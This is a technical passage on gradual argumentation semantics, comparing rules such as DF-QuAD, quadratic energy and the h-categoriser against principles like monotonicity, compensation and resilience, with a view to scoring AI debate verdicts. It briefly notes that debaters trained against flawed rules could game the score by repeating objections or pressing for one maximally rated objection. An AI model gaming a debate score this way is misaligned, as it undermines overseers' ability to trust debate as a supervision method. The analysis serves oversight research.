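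Monotonicity requires a weaker condition, that the aggregate never fall when one supporter gets stronger and never rise when one attacker does. With total support P and total attack N, one version of their aggregate is (P − N)² / (P + N) when P exceeds N. Its slope in P is (P − N)(P + 3N) / (P + N)², which is positive, and its slope in N is negative. The case where N exceeds P is symmetric. Their other version, which divides by the larger of P and N, also meets this condition.

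### Strict monotonicity against strict balance

Baroni and colleagues offer strict forms of both principles, but no rule for graphs with attacks and supports can satisfy the two strict forms together. Two claims are enough to show this:

```
x (0.5):  attacker 0.9,  supporters 0.3 and 0.3
y (0.5):  attacker 0.9,  supporters 0.3 and 0.31
```

The attackers and supporters have no replies, so each keeps its base score by condition 1 of balance. For both claims, neither side is stronger, so strict balance requires both to stay at 0.5. But y's triple is strictly more boosting than x's, because one supporter is at 0.31 instead of 0.3 and nothing else differs, so strict monotonicity requires y to be stronger than x. The exceptions at 0 and 1 do not remove the conflict, since both claims are at 0.5.

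The conflict disappears if either principle is weakened to its non-strict form. For example, one crude rule halves the base score when the attackers are stronger, moves it halfway to 1 when the supporters are stronger, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This rule satisfies strict balance and non-strict monotonicity. Quadratic energy satisfies strict monotonicity and non-strict balance, as long as base scores stay between 0 and 1. It raises the claim's score from 0.459 for x to 0.461 for y.

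The 2018 paper comes close to this result without stating it. Two rules from 2008 fail strict balance, and the paper lists one of them, the rule that adds strengths, as strictly monotonic. Every rule it lists as satisfying both strict balance and strict monotonicity accepts only attacks or only supports. The abstract of the 2019 version by Baroni and colleagues again presents strict and non-strict forms of both principles and mentions no conflict between them.

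Of the two, strict balance is the one to drop, since all 11 groups follow without it.

### Should every extra attacker count?

Plain monotonicity is hard to argue against in a debate verdict. Under a rule without it, a debater could lose by strengthening a supporter of their own claim, or gain by strengthening an objection to it. Training against such a rule would teach debaters to strengthen objections to their own claims. Cavatorta and Rago make a similar case for monotonicity when they use debate graphs to rank possible peace agreements for individual Israeli and Palestinian citizens. A clause that a citizen endorses supports every agreement that contains it and attacks every agreement that leaves it out. A clause that the citizen does not endorse attacks the agreements that contain it and supports the rest. Under a monotonic rule, an agreement never ranks below another if it is supported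 by all the clauses that support the other and at least one more.

They treat strict monotonicity as a separate question and give an example of what can happen without it. Under DF-QuAD, if one clause of strength 1 supports an agreement and another of strength 1 attacks it, the agreement scores 0.5 regardless of the other clauses. Two agreements may then tie even though the citizen prefers one of them on every clause where they differ.

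Plain monotonicity is a weak requirement, since even a rule that ignores all replies and returns the base score satisfies it. Balance with strict inequalities excludes that rule because it requires an unanswered living attacker to lower a claim's score, but it does not require a second attacker to lower the score further.

Whether a second attacker should weaken the argument further is disputed. The max-based rule is monotonic, but by design it uses only the strongest attacker. Amgoud and colleagues, who introduced the rule, say that even reasonable rules may violate the counting principle if they select particular attackers, and they value the principle mainly for comparing rules. A rule that uses only the strongest supporter is likewise monotonic but not strictly so.

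Repetition is a more practical reason to doubt strict monotonicity. If two reviewers report the same crash in different words, strict monotonicity requires the second report to lower the strength of the patch claim further, because the principle depends only on the attackers' strengths and not on their content. A rule that discounts overlapping attackers, and so gives an exact copy no effect, is designed to violate strict monotonicity. Strict monotonicity also gives a debater trained on the score a reason to keep adding objections for as long as the protocol allows, because each new attacker with strength above 0 lowers the strength of an opponent's claim unless it is already 0.

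These doubts concern the number of attackers, not the base score, so we can require a debate verdict to be strict in the base score without requiring strictness everywhere. The max-based rule is an example, since it satisfies proportionality but violates counting. It also responds to any change in the strongest attacker, provided that no other attacker is equally strong. If a debate's arguments are independent and the protocol limits its length, it is reasonable to require strictness in the base score, attackers and supporters, and DF-QuAD's failure to respond to further attackers is then a defect.

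## Many weak attackers or one strong attacker

Monotonicity does not rank two claims when one has more attackers and the other has a stronger one. Suppose both claims start at 0.5, and one has two attackers of strength 0.4 while the other has a single attacker of strength 0.7. Neither set of attackers is at least as strong as the other under the pairing method, so a monotonic rule may rank either claim higher. DF-QuAD ranks the claim with two attackers higher, at 0.18 to 0.15, while the weighted h-categoriser ranks it lower, at 0.28 to 0.29.

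### Three answers

In 2017, Amgoud and colleagues wrote the possible answers as three principles. Each compares two arguments, a and b, with equal base scores.

- Cardinality precedence: if a has more living attackers than b, then a is weaker than b, unless b is at 0.
- Quality precedence: if b has a living attacker that is stronger than every attacker of a, then a is stronger than b, unless a is at 0.
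- Compensation: in at least one graph, a has more living attackers than b, b has an attacker stronger than all of a's, and the two end up equally strong, above 0.

The word "living" in quality precedence comes from *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation* (Doder, Amgoud and Vesic, 2023). Without it, the principle contradicts neutrality. Suppose a has no attackers and b has one attacker of strength 0. Because a has no attackers, b's attacker is trivially stronger than all of them, so b would have to be weaker than a because of an attack with no force. Even the max-based rule, designed to satisfy quality precedence, gives a and b the same strength here.

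The 2017 paper illustrates the choice with a graph in which every base score is 1:

```
g --attacks--> c --attacks--> a
h --attacks--> d --attacks--> a
               j --attacks--> b
```

The argument a has two attackers, each weakened by a reply, and b has one attacker at full strength.

| Rule | c and d | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-based | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Card-based | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
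| Weighted h-categoriser | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the max-based rule, only the strongest attacker matters, so a's penalty is 0.5 and b's is 1, which makes a stronger. Under the card-based rule, the penalty is the number of attackers plus their average strength. This gives 2 + 0.33 for a and 1 + 1 for b, so b is stronger. The h-categoriser adds the attackers' strengths, and a and b tie because c and d contribute 0.5 each and j contributes 1. Quadratic energy also produces a tie, with both at 0.5. DF-QuAD gives a 1 and b 0, but this result doesn't compare many weak attackers with one strong one, because g and h have already reduced c and d to 0.

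Amgoud and colleagues illustrate cardinality precedence with a debate about who is the best YouTuber. A typical argument against YouTuber A is that some viewer follows B and not A. The argument would be stronger if the viewer were a celebrity, but counting followers is a good first step because people on social networks value large numbers. They illustrate quality precedence with debates that require expertise. If a Fields medallist asserts something and three students deny it, we would probably believe the medallist.

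The medallist example supports a weaker conclusion than quality precedence. Suppose the medallist is right 90% of the time and each student 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and we had no opinion beforehand. The medallist's word gives odds of 9 to 1, and the three students together give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, so we should side with the medallist. Six students would give odds of about 11.4 to 1 and outweigh the medallist. Quality precedence requires us to side with the medallist against any number of students, which makes sense only if the students are likely to share the same mistake.

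*Ranking Arguments With Compensation-Based Semantics* (Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, 2016) points out that compensation is common when a decision involves several criteria. Three criteria may each matter less than a fourth but together matter just as much. The paper gives the example of choosing between two houses. One is very expensive, and nobody has an answer to that objection. The other is far from the school, but there is a metro station in front of it and another school nearby, and two further objections to it have similar replies. Under the h-categoriser with all base scores at 1, each of these three objections has two attackers and falls to 1/3, so their combined strength equals that of the objection about price, which stays at 1.

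Amgoud and Ben-Naim had stated both precedences in 2013 for rules that rank arguments without scoring them. (Their version of cardinality precedence counts every attacker, living or not.) Their example is a choice between a red and a blue car, which both have five stars in a magazine. The magazine ignored the red car's price, which is 1,000 euros higher, and two risks with the blue car. It has a 50% chance of needing an engine repair and a 50% chance of being stolen, and either would cost the owner 2,000 euros. A friend's discount on repairs and a low local theft rate slightly weaken these two objections. Buying the red car seems right, but buying the blue one would seem right if the red car cost 4,000 euros more. The graph is the same in both versions, and Amgoud and Ben-Naim conclude that either precedence is rational.

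The example better supports compensation. After the replies, the two risks have an expected cost of roughly 900 euros each, or 1,800 together, against a price difference of 1,000 euros in one version and 4,000 in the other. Cardinality precedence favours the red car both times, because it has fewer objections. Quality precedence favours the blue car both times, because the price difference is larger than either risk alone. A rule that adds the attackers' strengths gets both versions right, provided the base scores are proportional to the costs.

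Both kinds of precedence would also be a poor fit for a debate verdict. Under cardinality precedence, two objections of strength 0.01 weaken a claim more than one objection of strength 1. Under quality precedence, one objection of strength 0.61 weakens a claim more than ten unrelated objections of strength 0.6.

### When the precedences conflict

Compensation is incompatible with both cardinality precedence and quality precedence. It requires arguments a and b to have equal strength, above 0, in at least one case where cardinality precedence requires a to be weaker than b and quality precedence requires a to be stronger.

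In the same case, the two precedences seem to contradict each other, and the 2017 paper states without proof that they are incompatible. But each has an exemption for strengths of 0, and a rule can satisfy both by relying on those exemptions. Consider this rule for graphs without loops:

```
σ(x) = 0       if x has a living attacker
σ(x) = τ(x)    otherwise
```

For cardinality precedence, suppose a has more living attackers than b, and b is above 0. Then a has at least one living attacker, so it is at 0 and is weaker than b, as required. For quality precedence, suppose b has a living attacker stronger than every attacker of a, and a is above 0. Then b is at 0 and is weaker than a, as required. The dilemma never arises, because any argument with a living attacker has strength 0. The rule extends to graphs with loops if we delete the arguments with base score 0, let the members of the grounded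 extension keep their base scores, and give every other argument 0.

This rule also satisfies stability, neutrality, counting, reinforcement and proportionality, but it violates resilience, the principle that an argument with a positive base score never ends at 0. Vesic (2021), in *Reasoning, arguing, ranking and aggregating*, restates the incompatibility with two added assumptions, stability and resilience. Resilience removes the exemptions. Stability guarantees that the dilemma can arise, because unanswered attackers keep their base scores as their strengths. We can therefore give argument *a* two such attackers with base scores of 0.3 and argument *b* one with a base score of 0.9. Cardinality precedence then requires *a* to be weaker than *b*, and quality precedence requires the reverse.

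### What quality precedence excludes

Quality precedence also conflicts with reinforcement, the principle that a stronger attacker does more damage. According to the 2017 paper, no rule can satisfy quality precedence together with independence, directionality, equivalence, resilience, reinforcement and stability. The paper gives no proof, but a short one exists that does not need directionality or equivalence.

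For every number t above 0 and up to 1, build a graph with two claims, p and q, that both have base score 1:

```
p(t):  attackers of strength t and t/2
q(t):  attackers of strength t and t/3     (same attacker of strength t)
```

Nothing attacks the attackers, so by stability we can give them any strengths we like.

1. The claims p(t) and q(t) differ only in one attacker, which is stronger for p(t). By resilience both claims are above 0, so by reinforcement q(t) is stronger than p(t). The scores between σ(p(t)) and σ(q(t)) therefore form an interval of positive length.
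2. Take a smaller number s and put its graph beside the one for t. By independence, no strength changes. The attacker of strength t is stronger than both attackers of p(s), so by quality precedence p(s) is stronger than q(t). The whole interval for s therefore lies above the whole interval for t.
3. It follows that every t has its own interval and that no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, and different intervals contain different fractions. But mathematicians can arrange all fractions in a single endless list, and Cantor proved that no such list can contain every number between 0 and 1. There are not enough fractions for all the intervals, so no such rule exists.

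Existing rules avoid the contradiction by violating different principles. Under the h-categoriser, the intervals overlap. The interval from p to q runs from 0.526 to 0.556 for t = 0.6 and from 0.535 to 0.564 for s = 0.58, so p(0.58) is weaker than q(0.6), which violates quality precedence. Under the max-based rule, p(t) and q(t) always tie, which shrinks each interval to a point and violates reinforcement.

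The same proof works with counting in place of reinforcement. Let q(t) have only the attacker of strength t, while p(t) keeps its two attackers. Counting then makes q(t) stronger than p(t), and the other steps are unchanged. Vesic lists nine principles, including counting, reinforcement and weakening, that no rule can satisfy together. Five principles are enough for a contradiction: quality precedence, independence, stability, resilience, and either counting or reinforcement.

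The obstacle comes from using real numbers as scores. A ranking without scores can compare the strongest attackers first, then break ties by the second strongest, and so on, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Economists use the same argument to show that no numerical utility function can represent preferences of this kind.

The result matters less if base scores are round numbers. Suppose every base score is a multiple of 0.01 and nothing attacks the attackers, so their strengths are also multiples of 0.01. A rule can then divide the base score by 1 plus a penalty, which is the sum of the strongest attacker's strength, 0.005 times the second's, 0.005² times the third's, and so on. The weaker attackers add less than 0.01 in total, so they can never outweigh a difference in the strongest, and the rule satisfies both quality precedence and reinforcement. But a second attacker of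 strength 0.3 adds only 0.0015 to the penalty, so in practice the rule behaves like the max-based rule.

Few rules satisfied quality precedence before 2017. *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks* proposed two rules that satisfy cardinality precedence, and *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) lists no earlier ranking rule that satisfies quality precedence. Amgoud and colleagues found only one older rule for graphs with base scores that satisfies it, the Iterative Schema, which accepts even an argument whose base score is 0.

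### Entering one objection five times

The table shows how much a debater could gain by repeating an argument. It gives the strength of a claim with base score 0.5 when an attacker of strength 0.3 is entered once and when it is entered five times. The last column replaces the copies with a single attacker of strength 0.9.

| Rule | Entered once | Entered five times | One attacker of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
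| DF-QuAD | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| MLP-based | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Euler-based | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Weighted h-categoriser | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Card-based | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Max-based | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Only the max-based rule ignores the copies. Under DF-QuAD, each copy removes 30% of the claim's remaining strength, so earlier copies lower it more than later ones. Quadratic energy squares the aggregate, so the first copy lowers the claim by 0.04 and the second by a further 0.09. An objection that is nearly harmless on its own therefore becomes serious when a debater repeats it.

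The last column shows how many weak attackers it takes to match a strong one under each rule. Under quadratic energy, the MLP-based rule, the Euler-based rule and the h-categoriser, three attackers of strength 0.3 have exactly the same effect as one of 0.9, because these rules add strengths. Under DF-QuAD, six attackers of 0.3 combine to 0.88 and seven to 0.92, so it takes seven to outdo one of 0.9. If the weak attackers have strength 0.1, it takes 22 to outdo one of 0.9 under DF-QuAD and ten under the rules that add.

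Further attackers have no effect under DF-QuAD once one attacker has strength 1, so a test that used only full-strength attackers would make DF-QuAD look immune to repetition. Under quadratic energy, a second full-strength attacker still weakens the claim. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, it lowers the strength of a claim with base score 1 from 0.5 to 0.2.

The number of attackers can be arbitrary even if nobody cheats. If a language model turns a transcript into a graph, it decides whether a long objection becomes one argument or three. Suppose that an evaluator would rate the whole objection 0.9 and each of its three parts 0.6. Under the h-categoriser, a claim with base score 0.5 ends at 0.26 if the objection is kept whole and at 0.18 if it is split. Under the max-based rule, splitting raises the claim's final score from 0.26 to 0.31, so the objecting debater would want to put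 everything into a single argument.

### Five reasons or one

Whether a fall from 0.35 to 0.08 is a defect depends on whether the five attackers are independent. Suppose each attacker reports a fault in a patch, each fault has a 30% chance of being real, any one of them would make the patch unsafe, and the base score reflects only other, unrelated risks. If the five faults are unrelated, DF-QuAD's 0.08 is right. If all five attackers report the same fault, the score should stay at 0.35. If the faults are distinct but tend to occur together, the right score is between the two.

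A practical test is whether the other four objections would still stand if somebody refuted one. If they would, the five are separate reasons. If a single reply, such as "the calling function already rejects long input", would refute all five, they are one reason.

Objections are not independent just because they are worded differently or come from different speakers, as the example of the two reviewers who reported the same crash shows. Five testers who each reproduce the crash on their own machines do add evidence, even though they all describe the same fault, because one tester's mistake need not affect the others. In the YouTuber example, each follower counts separately because the dispute is about the number of followers, provided that each account belongs to a different person.

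Every rule in the table satisfies equivalence and so treats the two cases alike. The max-based rule handles the copies correctly but not the faults, and DF-QuAD does the reverse. Distinguishing the two cases requires more information, either in the graph or as an extra input, such as the similarities that Amgoud and David use to adjust attackers' strengths.

Weights on the links can also supply it. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* defines versions of DF-QuAD and quadratic energy in which every link has a weight between 0 and 1. The rule multiplies each attacker's strength by this weight before combining it with the others. With weight 1 on one copy and 0 on the other four, both rules give the claim the score it would have with a single attacker. Sharing the weight equally is less convenient, because the correct share depends on the rule. Under quadratic energy,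 five weights of 0.2 add up to one full attacker, while under DF-QuAD each weight would have to be about 0.23.

### Rules with an adjustable exchange rate

Compensation is a very weak principle because, as Vesic remarks, a single graph with the right kind of tie is enough to satisfy it. A rule that ignored all attacks would qualify, since a and b would always tie. The trust-based rule also qualifies, although Doder and colleagues prove that no fixed number of weak attackers consistently offsets a strong one under it. Their definition differs from the 2017 one and counts any rule that violates both precedences as compensating, but the rule that ignores attacks still qualifies.

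A more useful question is how many attackers of one strength offset an attacker of another. Doder and colleagues define a family of rules in which the user sets this exchange rate with one parameter. They call it α, but it is p below because α already stands for the aggregate:

```
σ(x) = τ(x) / (1 + P(x))

P(x) = sum of σ(b)^p over x's attackers b               if p ≤ 1
P(x) = (sum of σ(b)^p over x's attackers b)^(1/p)       if p > 1
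```

When p = 1, this is the weighted h-categoriser. As p grows, the strongest attacker dominates the sum, and the rule approaches the max-based rule. As p approaches 0, σ(b)^p approaches 1 for every attacker with strength above 0, however weak, so the penalty approaches the number of such attackers. This limit is the card-based rule without the average that breaks ties. The max-based limit satisfies quality precedence, the card-based limit satisfies cardinality precedence, and every value of p between them gives a rule that compensates.

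To choose p, decide how many weak attackers should offset how many strong ones. If m attackers of strength c should do as much damage as n attackers of strength d, where m is larger than n and d is larger than c, then

```
m · c^p = n · d^p,   so   p = ln(m/n) / ln(d/c)
```

For example, if three attackers of strength 0.3 should offset one of 0.9, p is 1. If it should take ten, p is about 2.1. For a given p, the number needed depends only on the ratio of the strengths, so at p = 2.1 it also takes ten attackers of 0.2 to offset one of 0.6. Doder and colleagues prove that exactly one value of p fits each such choice, and that a suitable value exists even when the attackers on each side have different strengths. The larger group does more damage when p is near 0, and the group with the strongest attacker does more when p is large, so the two groups must do equal damage at some value in between.

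An earlier family from the 2016 paper applies only when all base scores are 1, and it uses the exponent 1/p for every value of p. In one of the paper's examples, one claim has a single unanswered attacker, while another has three attackers with one unanswered reply each. The three weakened attackers each have strength 1/2, so together they count as much as the single attacker when 3 × (1/2)^p = 1, which gives p ≈ 1.585. The h-categoriser adds their strengths to get 1.5, which is more than the single attacker's 1, so it ranks the claim with three attackers lower.

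But the 2016 family cannot produce a tie at any p if each weak attacker has at least as many unanswered replies as there are weak attackers. Suppose there are two weak attackers with three replies each, and p = 0.5. The 2023 formula gives each weak attacker a strength of 1/4. The square root of 1/4 is 1/2, so the two together offset one attacker at full strength. The 2016 formula gives each a strength of 0.1 and the two a combined penalty of 0.4, less than the penalty of 1 from one attacker at full strength. The 2023 formula drops the exponent 1/p when p is below 1, which also keeps penalties from growing without limit as p approaches 0.

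The copying test shows what p does to repetition, again with a base score of 0.5 and an attacker of strength 0.3:

| p | Entered once | Entered five times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| very large | 0.38 | 0.38 |

For every value of p, the rule satisfies anonymity, independence, directionality, equivalence, stability, neutrality, weakening, proportionality, resilience, reinforcement and counting. When p is large, though, counting and reinforcement have almost no practical effect. At p = 10, adding an attacker of strength 0.3 to one of strength 0.9 raises the penalty by less than 0.000002.

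The choice of p affects how arguments rank as well as their scores. Doder and colleagues prove that any two values of p give different rankings for some pair of arguments, so even a small change can reverse a comparison. A debater who knew p could work out how many weak objections it takes to outweigh a strong one.

The published family covers only attacks. Applying the same formula to the supporters and subtracting the attackers' total from theirs would preserve balance, but an equally strong attacker and supporter would no longer cancel exactly unless p were 1. At p = 2, for example, a lone attacker of strength 0.6 gives a net attack of 0.6, and adding an attacker and a supporter of strength 0.3 each reduces it to 0.37.

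A higher p also discounts separate reasons as much as duplicates. At p = 2, five equally strong attackers count as √5, or about 2.2, attackers, whether they describe five faults or one. This may be a reasonable compromise when objections usually overlap partly and nobody can say which ones do. If someone has already merged the duplicates, the discount is unjustified, and five independent faults should count as five.

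## How far attacks and supports may move a score

A rule for how many weak attackers equal a strong one does not settle how far attackers may move a claim's score. Resilience, as Amgoud and Ben-Naim define it for graphs with supports, requires an argument whose base score is strictly between 0 and 1 to have a final score strictly between 0 and 1. Open-mindedness requires that enough attackers of strength 1 bring any argument's score as close to 0 as we like, and that enough supporters of strength 1 bring it as close to 1 as we like. Conservativeness ties the size of the change to the strength of the individual attackers or supporters, so that many weak attackers cannot lower a score as far as a strong one can.

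Open-mindedness and resilience are compatible because a score can approach 0 without reaching it. Under quadratic energy, a claim with base score 0.5 and n unanswered attackers of strength 1 ends at 0.5 / (1 + n²). That is 0.25 for one attacker, 0.1 for two and 0.00005 for a hundred, but never 0. Potyka defined open-mindedness as a limit so that the two principles would not conflict.

### The lowest score each rule allows

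Potyka tests how far a rule can move a claim's score by giving the claim a base score of 0.9 and adding 1, 10 or 100 attackers of strength 0.9. The table shows the results of this test for all seven rules. The last column gives the lowest score for a claim with base score τ and no supporters.

| Rule | 1 attacker | 10 attackers | 100 attackers | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DF-QuAD | 0.09 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0, after one attacker of strength 1 |
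| Quadratic energy | 0.50 | 0.011 | below 0.001 | approaches 0 |
| MLP-based | 0.79 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | approaches 0, unless τ is 1 |
| Euler-based | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 | approaches τ² |
| Weighted h-categoriser | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.010 | approaches 0 |
| Card-based | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.009 | approaches 0 |
| Max-based | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | τ/2, after one attacker of strength 1 |

Under the Euler-based rule, a claim with a base score of 0.8 stays above 0.64 however strongly it is attacked. If the threshold for winning is one half, no objection can defeat a claim whose base score is above √0.5, or about 0.71. The evaluator's initial rating can therefore settle the debate before the other side speaks.

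The same limit also weakens rebuttals to objections. Suppose a claim with base score 0.5 has one attacker with base score 0.9. Under the Euler-based rule, the claim scores 0.377. Even unlimited rebuttals can lower the attacker only to 0.81, which raises the claim to 0.386. Under DF-QuAD, a single rebuttal of strength 1 reduces the attacker's score to 0 and returns the claim to 0.5. Supervision by debate depends on refutation having an effect, so the weakness of rebuttals is a stronger reason to avoid the Euler-based rule than the limit on direct attacks against the claim.

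The MLP-based and Euler-based rules cannot move a base score of 0 or 1, just as no evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1 under Bayes' theorem. Base scores close to 1 are also hard to move. A claim that starts at 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, and ln 99 is about 4.6, so under the MLP-based rule it takes five unanswered attackers of strength 1 to bring it below one half. If a language model rates arguments 0.99 when that precision isn't justified, the ratings can therefore decide the debate unintentionally.

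Sources disagree about whether DF-QuAD is open-minded. Potyka's 2018 report says that it is, because its influence function covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Spieler, Potyka and Staab (2021), in *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms*, mark it as failing, and Potyka and Booth (2024), in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, explain why. They require the limit to be 0 or 1 whatever other replies the argument has. Under DF-QuAD, a single attacker of strength 0.5 keeps the aggregate at or below 0.5, however many supporters follow. In terms of the combined attack A and combined support S, the limits are:

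```
highest score, with unlimited support:  1 − (1 − τ) · A
lowest score, with unlimited attack:    τ · S
```

A claim with base score 0.5 can therefore never rise above 0.55 if it has one attacker of strength 0.9, or fall below 0.45 if it has one supporter of that strength. The later definition is the useful one for debates, because both sides nearly always make arguments. Quadratic energy satisfies it, but the MLP-based rule does so only for base scores strictly between 0 and 1. This is why Spieler and colleagues give the MLP-based rule a tick in brackets, while Alfano and colleagues give it a cross.

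Tight limits may be worth accepting in graphs with loops because they can help repeated updates settle. The updates are certain to settle if each round shrinks the differences left by the previous one, which requires a rule that responds weakly to its inputs. Potyka proves that if the aggregate stays between −B and B and the slope of the influence function is at most λ, no score can move more than B · λ from its base score. Combining the Euler-based influence function with an aggregate that compares only the strongest attacker and supporter gives B = 1 and λ = 1/4. The scores then settle on every graph, but none can move more than 0.25 from its base score. A debate without loops doesn't need these limits, because a single pass always gives its scores. Even for graphs with loops, Potyka found examples where replacing each update with several smaller ones made the scores settle without changing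 the rule's limits.

### When one objection should be enough

Amgoud and Ben-Naim call resilience optional because its suitability depends on the kind of argument. In one of their examples, someone argues that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. The reply that Tweety is a penguin shows that the rule about birds does not apply, so it is reasonable to reject the argument completely. In another, Paula wants to eat at Senor Taco because it has the best Mexican food, and Paul answers that the food is much better elsewhere. Both are giving opinions, so Paul's reply is no reason to reject Paula's argument completely. Since a scoring rule cannot distinguish these kinds of argument, they prefer to rule out complete rejection.

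Most societal debates resemble the restaurant example more than the penguin example. In the employment debate, a forecast of job losses counts against an optimistic forecast without refuting it. But a demonstrated error defeats a mathematical proof, and a single input that crashes a function refutes the claim that no input does. For such cases, a rule that always leaves an attacked argument with some strength seems wrong.

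How much it leaves matters more than whether it leaves any. Suppose a proof has a base score of 0.9 and its only reply, of strength 1, identifies an error. DF-QuAD lowers the proof to 0, quadratic energy to 0.45, the MLP-based rule to 0.77 and the Euler-based rule to 0.86. A score of 0.001 would serve as well as 0 for any practical decision, and resilience allows it. A score of 0.77 would not, because the refuted proof still counts as good evidence for its theorem. If the theorem has a base score of 0.5 and no other replies, the MLP-based rule gives it 0.71 before anyone finds the error and 0.68 afterwards. It should go back to 0.5, as it does under DF-QuAD. (The error should attack the proof, not the theorem, which may have another proof.)

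Weighting the links can solve this problem without giving up resilience. The MLP-based rule allows any weight, and with a weight of −5 on its link, the demonstrated error lowers the proof's score from 0.9 to 0.06. Somebody has to decide which objections deserve that weight, but the decision is recorded, so the other side can dispute it.

DF-QuAD is vulnerable to a single mistaken rating. If an evaluator wrongly gives one objection a strength of 1, the claim it attacks falls to 0 unless the claim has supporters, and even unlimited support can only return the claim to its base score. The score can rise above that only if a successful attack weakens the objection. A debater trained under this rule would concentrate on getting one objection rated 1.

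Keeping base scores below 1 makes DF-QuAD resilient on loop-free graphs, since no combined attack or support can then reach 1. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's table lists it as violating resilience even in this case, which must be a mistake. The correction changes little in practice, because with base scores capped at 0.99, one objection can still lower a claim from 0.5 to 0.005. That drop is acceptable if the objection demonstrates an error, but not if the objection was rated too confidently.

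Resilience also prevents support from raising an uncertain argument's score to 1. Amgoud and Ben-Naim consider the argument that Tweety needs fuel because it flies like planes. A supporting argument that Tweety flies because it is a bird confirms one premise but does not justify the absurd inference, so it should not make the argument certain. They add a stricter principle, inertia, under which one new supporter may close at most half of the remaining distance to 1. For example, someone may argue that restaurant Y serves good food because restaurant X does and both are Italian. Learning that they use the same products strengthens the argument, but they may have different chefs. DF-QuAD violates inertia, since a supporter of strength 0.99 raises an argument from 0.1 to 0.991, while inertia allows at most 0.55.

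Whether the Euler-based formula satisfies inertia depends on the base of its exponential term. The exponent-based version uses 2 and satisfies inertia, because one supporter can at most double that term. The version with e violates inertia when, for example, a claim has a base score of 0.6 and one supporter of strength 1. The claim then scores 0.757, and a second such supporter raises it to 0.882, which closes 52% of the remaining gap to 1. Quadratic energy also violates inertia, since a second supporter of strength 1 closes 60% of the gap that the first one left.

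A debate verdict need not satisfy inertia. If a rule satisfied both inertia and duality, one new attacker could remove at most half of a claim's score, so the proof with the demonstrated error would keep at least 0.45. Giving the supporting argument a low strength handles the restaurant example better, because a shared supplier is weak evidence about the cooking.

### Limits set by the strongest reply

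Every open-minded rule among the seven adds strengths, so enough very weak arguments can have a large effect. Under quadratic energy, a hundred attackers of strength 0.01 halve a claim's score. Potyka and Booth give the example of film reviews, where many remarks that the acting was okay should not add up to the conclusion that it was great. They also want to score claims by how trustworthy their sources are, and to prevent a claim from becoming more believable than the sources that support it.

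Their first principle, absolute conservativeness, states this directly:

```
σ(x) ≥ the smaller of  τ(x)  and  1 − strength of the strongest attacker
σ(x) ≤ the larger of   τ(x)  and  strength of the strongest supporter
```

Absolute conservativeness conflicts with strengthening, the principle that an argument gains strength when its supporters are stronger than its attackers. If an argument with base score 0.5 has one supporter of strength 0.5 and no attackers, strengthening requires its strength to rise above 0.5, but absolute conservativeness keeps it at or below 0.5.

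Potyka and Booth construct a rule, TAC, that satisfies absolute conservativeness. It subtracts the strength of a claim's strongest attacker from that of its strongest supporter. If the difference is positive, the claim's final score is the higher of the difference and the base score. If the difference is negative, the final score is the lower of the base score and 1 plus the difference. A claim with a base score of 0.5, a supporter of 0.7 and an attacker of 0.3 has a difference of 0.4, so it stays at 0.5 although its supporter is much stronger than its attacker. TAC also cannot represent corroboration. Two independent witnesses who agree and are each right 70% of the time should together make us more than 70% sure, but TAC never raises a claim above the higher of its base score and its strongest supporter's strength.

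Relative conservativeness is weaker. It limits the fraction of the distance to 0 or 1 that the replies can move an argument:

```
fraction of the distance to 0  ≤  f( strength of the strongest attacker )
fraction of the distance to 1  ≤  f( strength of the strongest supporter )

f rises strictly, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1
```

If f(x) = x, attackers of strength 0.3 can remove at most 30% of a claim's base score, however many there are.

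Potyka and Booth say that DF-QuAD satisfies this principle, but it does not. Five attackers of strength 0.3 lower a claim from 0.5 to 0.08 under DF-QuAD, a loss of 83%. No other permitted f helps, because f(0.3) is always below 1, while the fraction removed by n attackers of strength 0.3 is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. The published proof relies on a product of several factors between 0 and 1 being at least as large as its smallest factor, but such a product is at most that large. DF-QuAD therefore would not give an auditor the protection against large numbers of weak arguments that this principle is meant to provide.

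A second new rule, CRC, does provide that protection and is also open-minded. It uses DF-QuAD's influence function with a different aggregate:

```
P = sum of the supporters' strengths
N = sum of the attackers' strengths
λ = P / (P + N)

α(x) = λ · (strongest supporter) − (1 − λ) · (strongest attacker)
```

The strongest argument on each side sets the limit, and each side's share of the total strength determines how close the result comes to that limit. With no supporters, λ is 0, so five attackers of strength 0.3 lower a claim from its base score of 0.5 to 0.35, just as one such attacker would.

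Under CRC, repeating an attack still lowers a claim's score when the claim has a supporter. If the supporter has strength 0.9, the claim scores 0.80 with one attacker of strength 0.3, 0.58 with five and 0.37 with a hundred. The attackers can never push the claim below 0.35, but enough of them can cancel a much stronger supporter, so debaters still have a reason to repeat objections. CRC also violates strict monotonicity, because strengthening the weaker of two supporters has no effect when there are no attackers.

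### Two more attackers than supporters

CRC takes into account how much argument there is on both sides, which quadratic energy ignores when it treats 102 attackers against 100 supporters like two against none. Alfano and colleagues' remedy for such nearly even debates is to divide by the volume of argument:

```
δ(x) = (P − N) · |P − N| / V

V = P + N                  (sum version)
V = the larger of P and N  (max version)
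```

If only one side has replied, V equals the size of the difference and δ is P − N. If both have replied, δ is smaller in size than P − N. When neither side has any strength, δ is 0.
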